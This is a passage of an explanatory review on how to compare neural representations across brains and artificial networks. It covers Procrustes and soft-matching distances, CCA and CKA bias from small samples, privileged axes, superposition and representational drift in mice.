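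Procrustes analysis usually compares average responses and leaves out the noise. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that it therefore can't distinguish systems that follow the same average path but fluctuate around it differently. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) extends shape distances to include the noise and applies them to recordings from the primary visual cortex of 31 mice. The mice differed more in the shape of their noise than in their average responses when they saw six striped patterns, but the reverse was true for 119 natural scenes.

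### From distances to readouts

Harvey and colleagues note that rotating a code does not affect the accuracy of a linear readout trained with a penalty on its squared weights. Stretching the code does affect it, because a weaker signal needs larger weights.

Harvey and colleagues also put limits on how far readouts from two codes can differ. P is the Procrustes distance between the codes after the analyst scales each to unit size. D² is the squared difference between the outputs of their best readouts, averaged over many random targets. R is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the disagreement between the codes effectively spans. Then

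P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

For X and C, P² is 0.4 and R is 2, so D² must lie between 0.08 and 0.72. Its actual value is 0.72, the upper limit. That limit shrinks to zero as P does, so a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts.

The reverse is less certain. With the same P² of 0.4 and an R of 50, D² can't exceed 0.03, so two codes with clearly different shapes can support readouts that differ very little on average. This is partly because the readouts' outputs get smaller as codes spread over more dimensions, and the largest possible D² is 4/R. At this P², D² is between 4 and 36 per cent of that maximum whether R is 2 or 50. A small D² between high-dimensional codes is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

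The inequality also leaves open the choice between Procrustes analysis and CCA, because it applies to responses that the analyst has first normalised to suit the penalty on the readout. If the penalty is on large weights, normalising only rescales the whole table, and P is the ordinary Procrustes distance. If the penalty is only on large outputs, normalising whitens the responses, and the same inequality supports a distance based on CCA. Those who favour rotations must therefore argue that large weights should be penalised, which may well be right for a brain.

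There is some direct evidence that the geometry of a code matters for behaviour. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, describes a study in *Nature Neuroscience* that derived a formula for how well knowledge transfers to new tasks, based on four geometric properties of neural activity. The researchers tested the formula on artificial networks and on data from rats and monkeys. But if four properties are enough, two codes could transfer equally well even though most of the distances between inputs differ from one code to the other. Procrustes analysis would count all those differences as dissimilarity.

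### Maps of brain regions and networks

Because Procrustes distances obey the triangle inequality, researchers can treat a large collection of systems as points in a space. Alex Williams, writing in The Transmitter, compares this to having a map.

Williams and colleagues made two such maps. The first used recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of data on the mouse visual system. For each of 48 brain regions, they pooled the neurons from all recording sessions, took the responses to 1,600 frames of a two-minute film clip and kept 100 principal components. They computed the Procrustes angle between every pair of regions and searched for 48 points in Euclidean space whose distances matched those angles. Two dimensions distorted the distances badly, but with about 20 dimensions, 95 per cent of the distances were within roughly 5 per cent of the original angles.

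Anatomically related regions lay close together on this map. Its main axis separated the cortex from the regions beneath it, and the layers of the primary visual cortex formed a cluster. A regression could also use a region's position to predict its rank in the visual hierarchy, which other researchers had worked out from the brain's wiring. The distances came only from responses to a film, so this agreement with anatomy is good evidence that they reflect something real. But because Williams and colleagues pooled neurons across sessions, the map can't show how much individual mice differ.

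For the second map, they drew 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of 423,624 network designs, and compared them at five depths. Networks that were close at one depth tended to be close at the others. A network's position predicted its test accuracy moderately well, even when the map used only the first layer. The first-layer result is surprising because that layer has the same design in every network, so any differences there must come from training signals passed back through the later layers.

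Neither map is evidence that rotations are the right transformations to allow. Researchers could also make a map by allowing relabelling, or whitening followed by rotation, since each gives a true distance. Rotations do have a practical advantage. When Williams and colleagues varied the number of inputs to convolutional networks, distances that allowed any linear transformation took more inputs to settle than distances that allowed only rotations.

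Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Differences in Neural Population Activity With Shape Metrics*, apply the approach to mice and non-human primates that were navigating, looking at images or making decisions. They leave the choice of allowed maps to the analyst, and use the distances to measure variation across subjects and brain regions and to relate the geometry of neural activity to behaviour. Relating a code to an animal's behaviour requires a separate response matrix for that animal, which the pooled recordings of 2021 couldn't provide.

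Williams hopes such comparisons will lead to mechanisms, as they once did for the kidney. In the 1960s, scientists found that species with a thicker inner region of the kidney produce more concentrated urine, which helped them confirm how the kidney works. A correlation between neural geometry and behaviour could be a similar clue, but researchers would still have to find the mechanism.

### What training fixes

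If training should have made two networks agree on the distances between their responses to different inputs, a difference in those distances is more informative. Mathematicians call a representation identifiable up to a set of maps if the training objective allows two solutions to differ only by a map in that set.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a strong result of this kind for contrastive learning in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of related inputs, such as two altered copies of one photograph. The encoder learns to give related inputs representations with a larger dot product than those of unrelated inputs. The proof assumes that an unknown process turns hidden factors z, such as an object's position and lighting, into each input x. Under certain conditions, the encoder's output f(x) recovers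 z up to a rotation and an overall scale.

Their proof first shows that, with unlimited unrelated inputs, the loss measures how far the encoder's implied probabilities for a partner are from the true ones. The true probability that z̃ is the partner of z is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), and the encoder's is proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), where κ and τ are constants. The loss is lowest when the two agree for every pair, which requires f(x)·f(x̃) = κτ z·z̃. The encoder therefore preserves all dot products up to a constant factor, and the only maps of a sphere that do this are rotations with an overall scaling. Two encoders that meet these conditions both rotate the same hidden factors, so their outputs are rotations of each other, apart from scale.

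The guarantee changes with the training objective.

| Training objective | What remains undetermined | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, outputs on a sphere | Rotation and overall scale | Hidden factors spread evenly over a sphere; partners follow the distribution above; different factors always give different inputs; a flexible encoder reaches the lowest loss; unlimited unrelated inputs |
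| Contrastive, using a distance other than the straight-line one | Order, sign and scale of the factors | Factors spread evenly over a bounded convex region, such as a box; the loss uses the same kind of distance that governs the partners; otherwise as above |
| Predicting an answer with cross-entropy | Any invertible linear map | Two models give exactly equal probabilities; enough possible answers with independent answer vectors |

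Real data are unlikely to meet the contrastive assumptions exactly, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested what happens when data violate them. They passed ten hidden factors through a random network and trained encoders on the result. A linear fit between the true and learned factors explained 99.4 per cent of the variance when the assumptions held, and between 98.1 and 99.9 per cent when the distributions violated them. When the true and learned factors both lie on spheres, the only linear maps from one to the other are rotations with scaling, so in those tests the near-perfect fit is good evidence for a rotation, although it doesn't test for one directly. Recovery got much worse when the hidden factors were more tightly bunched than the partners, because partners were then no more alike than unrelated inputs.

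The result in the second row of the table depended more on the assumptions. The correlation between individual true and learned factors was at least 98 per cent when the assumptions held, but fell to 58 per cent when the partners followed a normal distribution and the encoder's outputs had no bounds. A normal distribution with equal spread in all directions looks the same after any rotation, so training could not find the original axes.

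Classifiers and language models have only the weaker guarantee in the last row, which comes from the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. The theorem covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, an earlier language model from Google. It still allows individual units to be rescaled, for example, because doubling one unit of the final representation and halving the matching entry in every answer vector leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged.

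The contrastive encoder doesn't have this freedom because the same encoder produces both sides of the dot product. Doubling a unit's output doubles it on both sides, so the changes don't cancel. A linear map A leaves every such dot product unchanged only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which is the definition of a rotation. A contrastive method that used a separate encoder for each side and didn't require outputs to lie on a sphere would not be limited to rotations in this way.

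*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates two learned representations to each other, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem relates a learned representation to the true factors behind the data. The paper aims to connect the linear structure of learned representations to those factors too.

These theorems describe only what the objective guarantees, and the training process may determine more. Kornblith and colleagues found that the large principal components are similar across networks, which suggests that scale can match even when the objective doesn't require it.

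### When scale is arbitrary

The best argument against allowing only rotations is that scale can also be arbitrary in a network's earlier layers. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on their input if it is positive and give zero otherwise. If someone multiplies one such unit's incoming weights and added constant by ten, and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the network still computes exactly the same function. But distances in that layer now depend mostly on that one unit, so the Procrustes score between the original and altered networks would fall.

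Noise in the weights weakens the argument for allowing stretching as well as rotation. In a chain of two weights whose product must be 4, the pairs 2 × 2 and 4 × 1 compute the same function. If each weight has a small random error with variance s², and the input has a variance of 1, the expected squared error in the output is about s² times the sum of the squared weights. That gives 8s² for the first pair and 17s² for the second, so the balanced pair should work better when weights are unreliable. In a linear network with one hidden layer, rotating that layer leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, while stretching it usually doesn't. Unreliable weights therefore favor a particular scale for each direction, but not a particular rotation.

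*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, robustness to noise in the weights ensures that networks with the same function have matching representations. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not ensure this. Synapse strengths fluctuate, so the result is a good reason to expect scale to be meaningful in brains. Artificial networks usually have reliable weights, but many training procedures penalise the sum of squared weights, which has a similar effect. The paper also shows that nonlinear networks can have the same function but differently shaped representations.

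Partial whitening is a compromise between keeping scale and ignoring it. Williams and colleagues' version gives a true distance at every value of α, so researchers can still make maps with it. But, as with the penalty in regularised CCA, they have no theory for choosing the value that suits a given brain or network.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses full whitening (α = 0) after reducing each layer to 100 dimensions. The stated reason is that ignoring more differences makes distances easier to interpret across layers of different shapes and types. This is sensible when comparing a convolutional layer with a fully connected one, since their scales may differ just because of their design. It is harder to justify for two networks with the same architecture and training, or for the same brain area in two animals. Their scales arise in the same way, so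 a difference between them is more likely to be informative.

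## The case for matching individual neurons, and where it fails

Networks X and B in the worked example get a perfect Procrustes score, even though their units differ in tuning (what each unit responds to). If two systems developed in the same way, such a difference could be as informative as a difference in scale. Researchers who take this view allow only relabelling of units.

### Why the axes might carry meaning

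A neural network doesn't treat all directions alike, because its activation function acts on each unit separately. In the three-picture example, rotating the code by 45° gave the dog the responses (−0.7, 0.7), measured relative to the cat. If the cat evokes no response, those numbers are the units' actual outputs, and a rectified linear unit can't output −0.7. This layer therefore couldn't have produced the rotated code, even though the next layer could read it with different weights. The usual defence of ignoring rotations is that the next layer's weights can absorb them, and Khosla and Williams (2023) raise this objection to it in *Soft Matching Distance*.

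Neurons can't fire at negative rates, and each belongs to a type with its own shape, chemistry and connections. A rotation can add an excitatory cell's activity to an inhibitory cell's, and the mixture may not match anything a real cell does.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the point about activation functions into a theorem. The output of a rectified linear unit has a kink, a sudden change of slope, where its input crosses zero. Suppose that, at two successive layers, an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift, exactly relates the inputs to one network's units to the inputs to the other's. Such a map can't remove a kink, so both networks must have their kinks at the same task inputs. If a unit in the second network received the sum of the inputs to two units in the first, its kink would fall where that sum is zero, and the first network has no kink there.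 Every unit that the task uses must therefore have a counterpart in the other network that receives the same input, apart from a scale factor. A unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer gives it some weight.

The theorem also gives a minimum share of matching units. If solving the task requires using at least m of a layer's d units, then at least m/d of the layer's units have counterparts. A task that needs 60 units guarantees a 60 per cent match in a layer of 100, but only 6 per cent in a layer of 1,000. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for networks with no units to spare, a linear match at the last layer extends back through all the earlier ones. For such networks, it would hardly matter whether an analyst used CCA or matched single units. But large networks usually have many units to spare, and fitted maps are never exact. The paper also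 proves versions of the theorem for approximate maps, with correspondingly weaker guarantees.

### Matching networks of different sizes

The linear assignment method described earlier finds the best relabelling of two networks with equal numbers of units. Khosla and Williams extend it to unequal numbers with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods as cheaply as possible. Each unit in the first network is like a warehouse holding an equal share of the stock, and each unit in the second is like a shop that needs an equal share. Sending stock from unit i to unit j costs ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², the squared distance between the two units' lists of responses. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount sent from i to j, the soft matching distance is

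d = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ).

When the networks are the same size, at least one optimal plan assigns each unit's full weight to a single partner, so the method gives the same answer as one-to-one matching, apart from a constant factor. When they differ in size, some units must split their weight among several partners. The distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Analysts who prefer a similarity score can instead score each pair of units by their correlation and choose the plan with the highest weighted total.

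A simpler method pairs each unit with its most similar counterpart and lets several units share the same counterpart, but this favours large networks. Suppose two networks have three units each and nothing in common, and a third network has six units that are copies of theirs. The simpler method scores both small networks as perfect matches to the large one, even though the small networks score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

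### How much of the tuning is shared

To test whether the axes are arbitrary, Khosla and Williams gradually applied a random rotation to one network's code and matched its units to a second network's at each step. If the axes were arbitrary, the matching score should stay the same on average. In convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, whether the two networks differed in starting weights, architecture or training images.

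In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues found consistent axes across individuals' brains, across artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones, and generalise better under biologically realistic constraints.

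Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested more directly whether good axes help. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), they trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. At every layer they tested, the networks that matched the reference classified more accurately, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. But a network can lower its soft matching score by changing the distances between inputs as well as by changing its axes, so the networks trained to avoid a match may have lost useful geometry as well as useful axes. Changing only the axes while holding the distances fixed would separate the two effects.

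The effect is much smaller in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) gave 627 sentences to 12 models from six families. They used some of the sentences to match each unit in one model with the most correlated unit in another, then measured each pair's correlation on held-out sentences. Between Pythia-160M, a small open model, and the other models, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Even two copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed reached just 0.30.

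They also matched the models' units to fMRI voxels from people reading the same sentences, and to labels and ratings of linguistic features.

| What the units were matched to | Average drop in correlation after random rotation | Cases showing a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model's units | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain voxels, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain voxels, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
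| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category names | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

De Varda and colleagues let several units share a partner, which favours wide models. This bias can't explain the drops after rotation, because rotation doesn't change a model's width. The results are consistent enough that the axes almost certainly matter to some extent. In the brain data, rotation reduced the correlation by 17 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in the other, though the correlations were below 0.08 before rotation.

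Between models, however, more than nine tenths of the correlation remained after a random rotation, so most of it presumably comes from shared geometry. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best unit-by-unit match. On held-out data, it gave a better match than the original axes for every model and every target. They describe the axes as "partially canonical". According to them, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in sensory areas of the brain and in convolutional networks.

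### A layer with no activation function of its own

De Varda and colleagues took their measurements from the residual stream, a running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output. No activation function acts on the units of this total, so nothing obvious favours its axes over other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes privileged if something encourages a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, to line up with them. The paper gives word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, as an example of a layer without privileged axes. Researchers can find a gender direction by subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man", but have no reason to expect any single number in an embedding to be special.

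The kink theorem doesn't apply to the residual stream either, so the small effect there needs another explanation. One candidate is Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. De Varda and colleagues suggest this might let a residual stream unit take most of its input from a few neurons. Those neurons do have activation functions, and the unit could end up with similar tuning.

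In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It grew at all five model sizes, mostly in the later part of training. This is consistent with training producing the advantage, but it doesn't show that Adam is responsible. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the axes.

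Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, also found specialised units in layers whose outputs pass through no activation function. They used image models to predict one person's brain scans, kept only the units with the largest regression weights, and refitted the regression. In some vision transformers, a small share of the original units predicted the scans as well as the same share of principal components did, but randomly rotated units did not match the components. Among models with the same architecture, those trained on captions or without labels had more specialised units than those trained to classify. The lack of an activation function is therefore a poor reason to assume that a layer's axes are arbitrary, and an analyst can check by rotating the layer and matching again.

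### Units that split, merge or carry several features

Even when activation functions encourage features to line up with individual neurons, two networks may divide the same information among their neurons differently. Li and colleagues studied four image classifiers. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary of that study, neurons in different networks spanned overlapping subspaces, although individual neurons differed.

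Suppose one network has a unit for vehicles and a unit for animals, while another has an identical animal unit but separate units for cars and trucks. Adding the car and truck units reproduces the vehicle unit exactly, so linear prediction from the second network to the first is perfect. But if each unit's responses to a car, a truck, a dog and a cat are scaled to length 1, without subtracting averages, the vehicle unit's similarity to each of the car and truck units is only 0.71. The soft matching score between the networks is 0.69. Part of the loss arises because every unit must use up its whole share. For example, duplicating the vehicle unit in the first network and comparing the result with the original gives 0.83, even though the duplicate adds no information.

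Matching groups of units could avoid this problem. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Liwei Wang and colleagues looked for sets of neurons in two networks that span the same subspace. This approach would match the vehicle unit with the car and truck units together. They found less agreement between corresponding convolutional layers than they had expected, so splitting and merging can't fully explain why individual neurons fail to match.

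The same is true in language models. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. They studied neurons with activation functions, where the case for meaningful axes is strongest, and found that only 1 to 5 per cent had consistent counterparts across the models.

Superposition may account for many of these failures. A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little, which works best when few features are active at once. For example, a two-unit layer can hold three features at 120° to one another, and each unit then responds to at least two of them. If a second network has the same arrangement turned by 45°, a rotation makes the two codes identical, while the best relabelling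 of the units gives a cosine of only 0.71. With more features, two networks may also place different ones close together, and then a rotation can't align them either. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, features often fail to line up with the axes even when a network has an incentive to align them.

Superposition doesn't make every unit arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated things and still prefer one of them more strongly than a random mixture of units would. The small but consistent drops they found after rotation are what we'd expect from such units.

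### Recordings that catch different cells

Matching neurons between animals can also fail, whatever the code, because researchers record only a small fraction of the neurons. Suppose two monkeys each had a million neurons in some area, and every neuron in one had exactly one true counterpart in the other. If researchers recorded 100 neurons at random from each monkey, the expected number of true pairs in the recordings would be 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, so only about one such comparison in a hundred would include a true pair.

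Matching by tuning can still succeed if many neurons in each brain have similar tuning, but a low score may only mean that the electrodes picked up different cells. Researchers could estimate how much this lowers the score by splitting one animal's neurons into two random halves and matching the halves. If two animals match about as well as two halves of one animal, the recordings give no evidence that the animals differ.

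Pairing voxels by location can miss similarities between brains. *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025) compared human brain scans and found that, in regions late in the cortical hierarchy, the geometry of responses was similar across people even though their locations differed.

### The same neurons, weeks later

If these were the only obstacles, matching should work whenever researchers know which neurons correspond. They can test this by tracking the same neurons in one animal for weeks, so that each neuron is its own counterpart.

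In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that travelled around a figure-8 maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. They divided the maze into 36 positions and compared the population's activity at each position between sessions, pairing every neuron with itself. The correlation averaged 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart. The decline remained after they accounted for changes in the mice's movements and in the forces the mice applied to the headstage.

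The relations between positions hardly changed. Peters and colleagues calculated how similar the population's activity was at every pair of positions, and these similarities had a correlation of 0.957 between sessions. Across all pairs of sessions, matching neurons by identity gave an average correlation of 0.334, and Procrustes analysis raised it to 0.979. Procrustes analysis reached 0.497 on shuffled data, so a rotation can produce that much agreement without any real correspondence. This control is probably too lenient, because shuffling the positions also destroys the smooth similarity between neighbouring stretches of track. Shifting all the positions along the track by the same amount would be a harder test. But the evidence for stable geometry doesn't depend on a fitted map, because Peters and colleagues calculated the similarities separately for each session.

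This comparison doesn't show that the code rotated in a way that mixed units. Pairing each neuron with itself would also fail if neurons had exchanged roles, but relabelling them could then restore the match. Soft matching, which matches neurons by tuning, could therefore succeed where matching by identity fails. To tell the two kinds of change apart, researchers would have to compare the best relabelling with the best rotation on the same recordings.

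In *Stars2Cells*, Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues (2026) describe a case that looks more like neurons exchanging roles. They followed neurons in the striatum of six rats that pressed a lever for the opioid fentanyl. The share of neurons that responded to a press did not change significantly with the drug's concentration. But from one session to the next, 52 to 57 per cent of the tracked neurons switched between responding and not responding, so a neuron's behaviour in one session predicted its behaviour in the next no better than chance. The turnover was just as high between sessions with the same concentration.

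Faulty tracking would also produce such complete turnover. Peden-Asarch and colleagues argue that stable neurons would have shown about 94 per cent agreement, but that figure comes from simulated recordings, and they acknowledge that there is no independent way to check each neuron's identity in real ones. The software also followed only 41.6 per cent of the first session's neurons through all four sessions. Some of the turnover is probably real, but it may be less than complete.

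Tuning doesn't always drift this much. Sylte, Muysers and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex*, recorded from six mice on days 1, 3 and 9 while holding them up by the tail, which makes them alternate between struggling and keeping still. Neurons that preferred one of the two states tended to keep that preference. A decoder trained on the first day distinguished struggling from stillness about as accurately on the later days as on the first. But this result covers only the cells that were active on all three days, about 40 per cent, and these may also be the ones with the steadiest tuning. The study was also much shorter than the maze study, and the behaviour was innate.

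Drift limits what a comparison between animals can show. If a mouse's neurons match themselves at only 0.12 after several weeks, a low neuron-by-neuron score between two mice doesn't show that their codes differ more than one mouse's code differs from itself over time. A fair comparison would measure drift within each animal over a similar interval. Matching by identity is still useful for testing whether the same cells keep the same role, but a brain area can change completely by that standard while the relations between its activity patterns stay the same.

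### Animals whose neurons have names

In some animals, researchers can identify the same neuron in every individual. This is true of many insect neurons and of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, each with a name, a typical position and a largely consistent set of connections. Researchers who can identify the recorded cells can compare two worms neuron by neuron without fitting a map. Allowing rotations would discard the known pairing and could hide a real difference, such as two neurons that have exchanged roles.

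Some artificial networks have the same advantage. If developers fine-tune two copies of one network on different data, their units start out matched by number. Unit 12 in one copy remains a sensible match for unit 12 in the other unless fine-tuning changes either unit substantially.

### Matching learned features instead of neurons

If superposition spreads features across units, researchers could recover the features first and match those. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has units, so features that share units can have separate entries. Researchers train one autoencoder for each model and then pair the entries that become active on the same inputs. Unlike CCA, this procedure learns each model's features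 without reference to the other model, so a good match does not come from fitting the two models to each other.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives some support to matching learned dimensions, although it did not rely on sparse dictionaries. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that diverse networks share. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. However, a few strong dimensions can dominate such a similarity score, so this result doesn't mean that so few dimensions hold most of what a network represents.

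The language-model results also suggest that directions are better candidates for matching than units. De Varda and colleagues found that a single rotation fitted to all 16 of their linguistic tasks worked as well as a separate rotation for each task. The features in those tasks therefore seem to fit on one set of axes that differs from the model's own. But there were far fewer features than units, so we can infer little from this about what happens when a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions.

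The features in a sparse dictionary also depend on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained autoencoders on the same activity from one language model, Llama 3 8B, changing just the seed. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each shared only around 30 per cent of their features. A failed match between two models may therefore reflect the autoencoders' seeds. Before comparing models, researchers should train several dictionaries for each one and measure how many features those dictionaries share.

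Some researchers now doubt that the dictionaries are necessary. De Varda and colleagues cite two works from 2026. In one, circuits traced through a transformer's own neurons were as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. The other, an essay, argues that neurons are already interpretable enough to study directly. Both concern neurons with activation functions. A neuron can also help explain one model without having a counterpart in another, and the low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 suggests that many neurons have no counterpart.

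## How much agreement comes from small samples, flexible fitting and searching

When researchers match single neurons, they can miss a real match if they record too few of them. When they fit a map between systems instead, they usually overestimate similarity, because fitting with too few inputs makes unrelated systems look alike.

### Perfect correlations between random numbers

Suppose two networks have 60 units each, and each unit's response to each of 100 inputs is an independent random number. The networks have nothing in common, but CCA will find at least 21 pairs of directions that correlate perfectly.

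To see why, we can treat each unit as a list of its 100 responses. After centring, each list sums to zero, so the lists lie in a space of 99 dimensions. The weighted sums of each network's units fill 60 of those dimensions, so the two sets must overlap in at least 60 + 60 − 99 = 21 dimensions. Every list in the overlap is a weighted sum of either network's units, which gives 21 canonical correlations of 1. The other 39 are lower. On average, a random direction has 60/99 of its squared length inside any given 60-dimensional set, so the mean squared canonical correlation is about 0.61. Adding units raises the correlations until they all equal 1, as in the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues.

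Reducing each network to ten dimensions lowers the mean squared correlation to 10/99, or about 0.10, but the largest correlation stays high, at about 0.60 for 100 inputs. This follows from a formula in *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to finance. If both systems have the same number of dimensions, and c is that number divided by the number of inputs minus one, the largest squared correlation is close to 4c(1 − c) as long as c is below a half.

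| Inputs | Dimensions per system | Mean squared correlation by chance | Largest correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.006 | 0.15 |

The chance level also depends on how the analyst summarizes the correlations. With 100 inputs and ten dimensions, the mean expected by chance is about 0.27 across all ten correlations and a little over 0.4 across the top four, the summary that Safaie and colleagues used. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review, notes that the squared correlations between independent data sets are inversely proportional to the number of samples, so using ten times as many inputs makes them roughly ten times smaller.

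All of this assumes independent inputs, but consecutive moments in a neural recording are not independent. A firing rate that is high now will probably still be high 30 milliseconds later, so the next row of the table adds little new information. Two unrelated signals that drift slowly can easily rise and fall together for a while.

If each moment in one signal has a correlation of a with the moment before, and the corresponding correlation in the other signal is b, a standard approximation is that n moments are equivalent to about n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab) independent ones. With a and b both at 0.9, a continuous recording of 1,800 moments is equivalent to only about 190. For ten dimensions, this raises the largest chance correlation from 0.15 to roughly 0.45, so an analyst who treated all 1,800 moments as independent would badly underestimate it. Safaie and colleagues' random windows and artificial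 data are useful controls partly because both keep the smoothness of real activity.

### Shape distances from few inputs

Procrustes analysis allows fewer maps than CCA, but a rotation of 60 dimensions still has 1,770 adjustable angles. With few inputs, the best rotation partly fits chance similarities. The score sums singular values, which are never negative, so chance overlaps in different directions accumulate instead of cancelling out.

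Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, studied how many inputs are needed to estimate a distance accurately. They proved that, for N units and M inputs, the error in the squared distance per unit shrinks at least as fast as N/√M, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error may therefore take four times as many inputs, and doubling the number of units may also take four times as many to keep the error constant. They also constructed a case in which the error is proportional to √N/√M. This means no general guarantee can make the error shrink faster than 1/√M as inputs are added, but doubling the units might require only twice as many inputs.

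Pospisil and colleagues also devised a less biased estimator. The sum of the singular values of the cross-product matrix is hard to estimate without bias because it is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of that matrix times its transpose. Unbiased estimates exist for averages of whole powers of the eigenvalues, but not for averages of their square roots. The estimator therefore approximates the square root with a polynomial, estimates each power separately and adds up the results. A polynomial with more terms follows the square root more closely but makes the estimate noisier, so the analyst sets a limit on the bias and an optimisation finds the coefficients. The worst possible bias and the estimated noise together give a confidence interval.

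They tested the estimator on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw 2,800 natural images twice. For a true similarity of 0, they compared the responses of different neurons to different images. The ordinary score was clearly above zero, while the new estimate was close to zero. For a true similarity of 1, they compared the same 40 neurons on the two repeats. In this test the ordinary score was more accurate. The new estimate was too low, and its interval covered nearly the whole range.

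Then they compared two sets of 40 neurons from the same recording. With 400 images, the new estimate was near 0.5, but the interval ran from 0 to 1. With all 2,800 images, the true similarity was probably between 0.25 and 0.75. These were the neurons with the clearest signals, in one region of one animal. A comparison of two animals that uses a few hundred images and a single Procrustes score is probably at least this uncertain.

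The bias also varies between systems. Pospisil and colleagues found, in two copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, that the bias depended on how quickly the variance falls off from one direction to the next. If a large survey of networks uses too few images, differences in dimensionality could therefore look like differences in shape.

### CKA and the diagonal of the table

Linear CKA doesn't fit a map between the two systems, but it is still biased upwards. It compares two input-by-input tables, one for each system, in which each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's response pattern with itself. That product is never negative, so both tables have large entries along the diagonal even when the systems are unrelated.

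Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after random re-pairing of m inputs:

chance CKA = √(R₁R₂) / (m − 1).

R₁ and R₂ are the two codes' participation ratios, which measure how many dimensions the variance effectively fills. Each is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. If each code has equal variance in 60 dimensions, both ratios are 60, and chance CKA with 100 inputs is 0.61, the same as for CCA. If most of the variance lies in a few of those dimensions and both ratios are only 5, chance CKA falls to 0.05, while chance CCA stays at 0.61. CKA is therefore usually safer than CCA when inputs are scarce.

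*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding random noise to one representation raised its ordinary CKA score with another. The formula also explains this result. Noise spreads variance over more dimensions, which raises the participation ratio and therefore the chance level.

Debiased CKA corrects this by leaving out the diagonal. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on modelling drugs, writes out the correction. K and L are the two tables, K₀ and L₀ are the same tables with zeros on the diagonal, n is the number of inputs, and **1** is a column of ones:

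h(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + (**1**ᵀK₀**1**)(**1**ᵀL₀**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK₀L₀**1**) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

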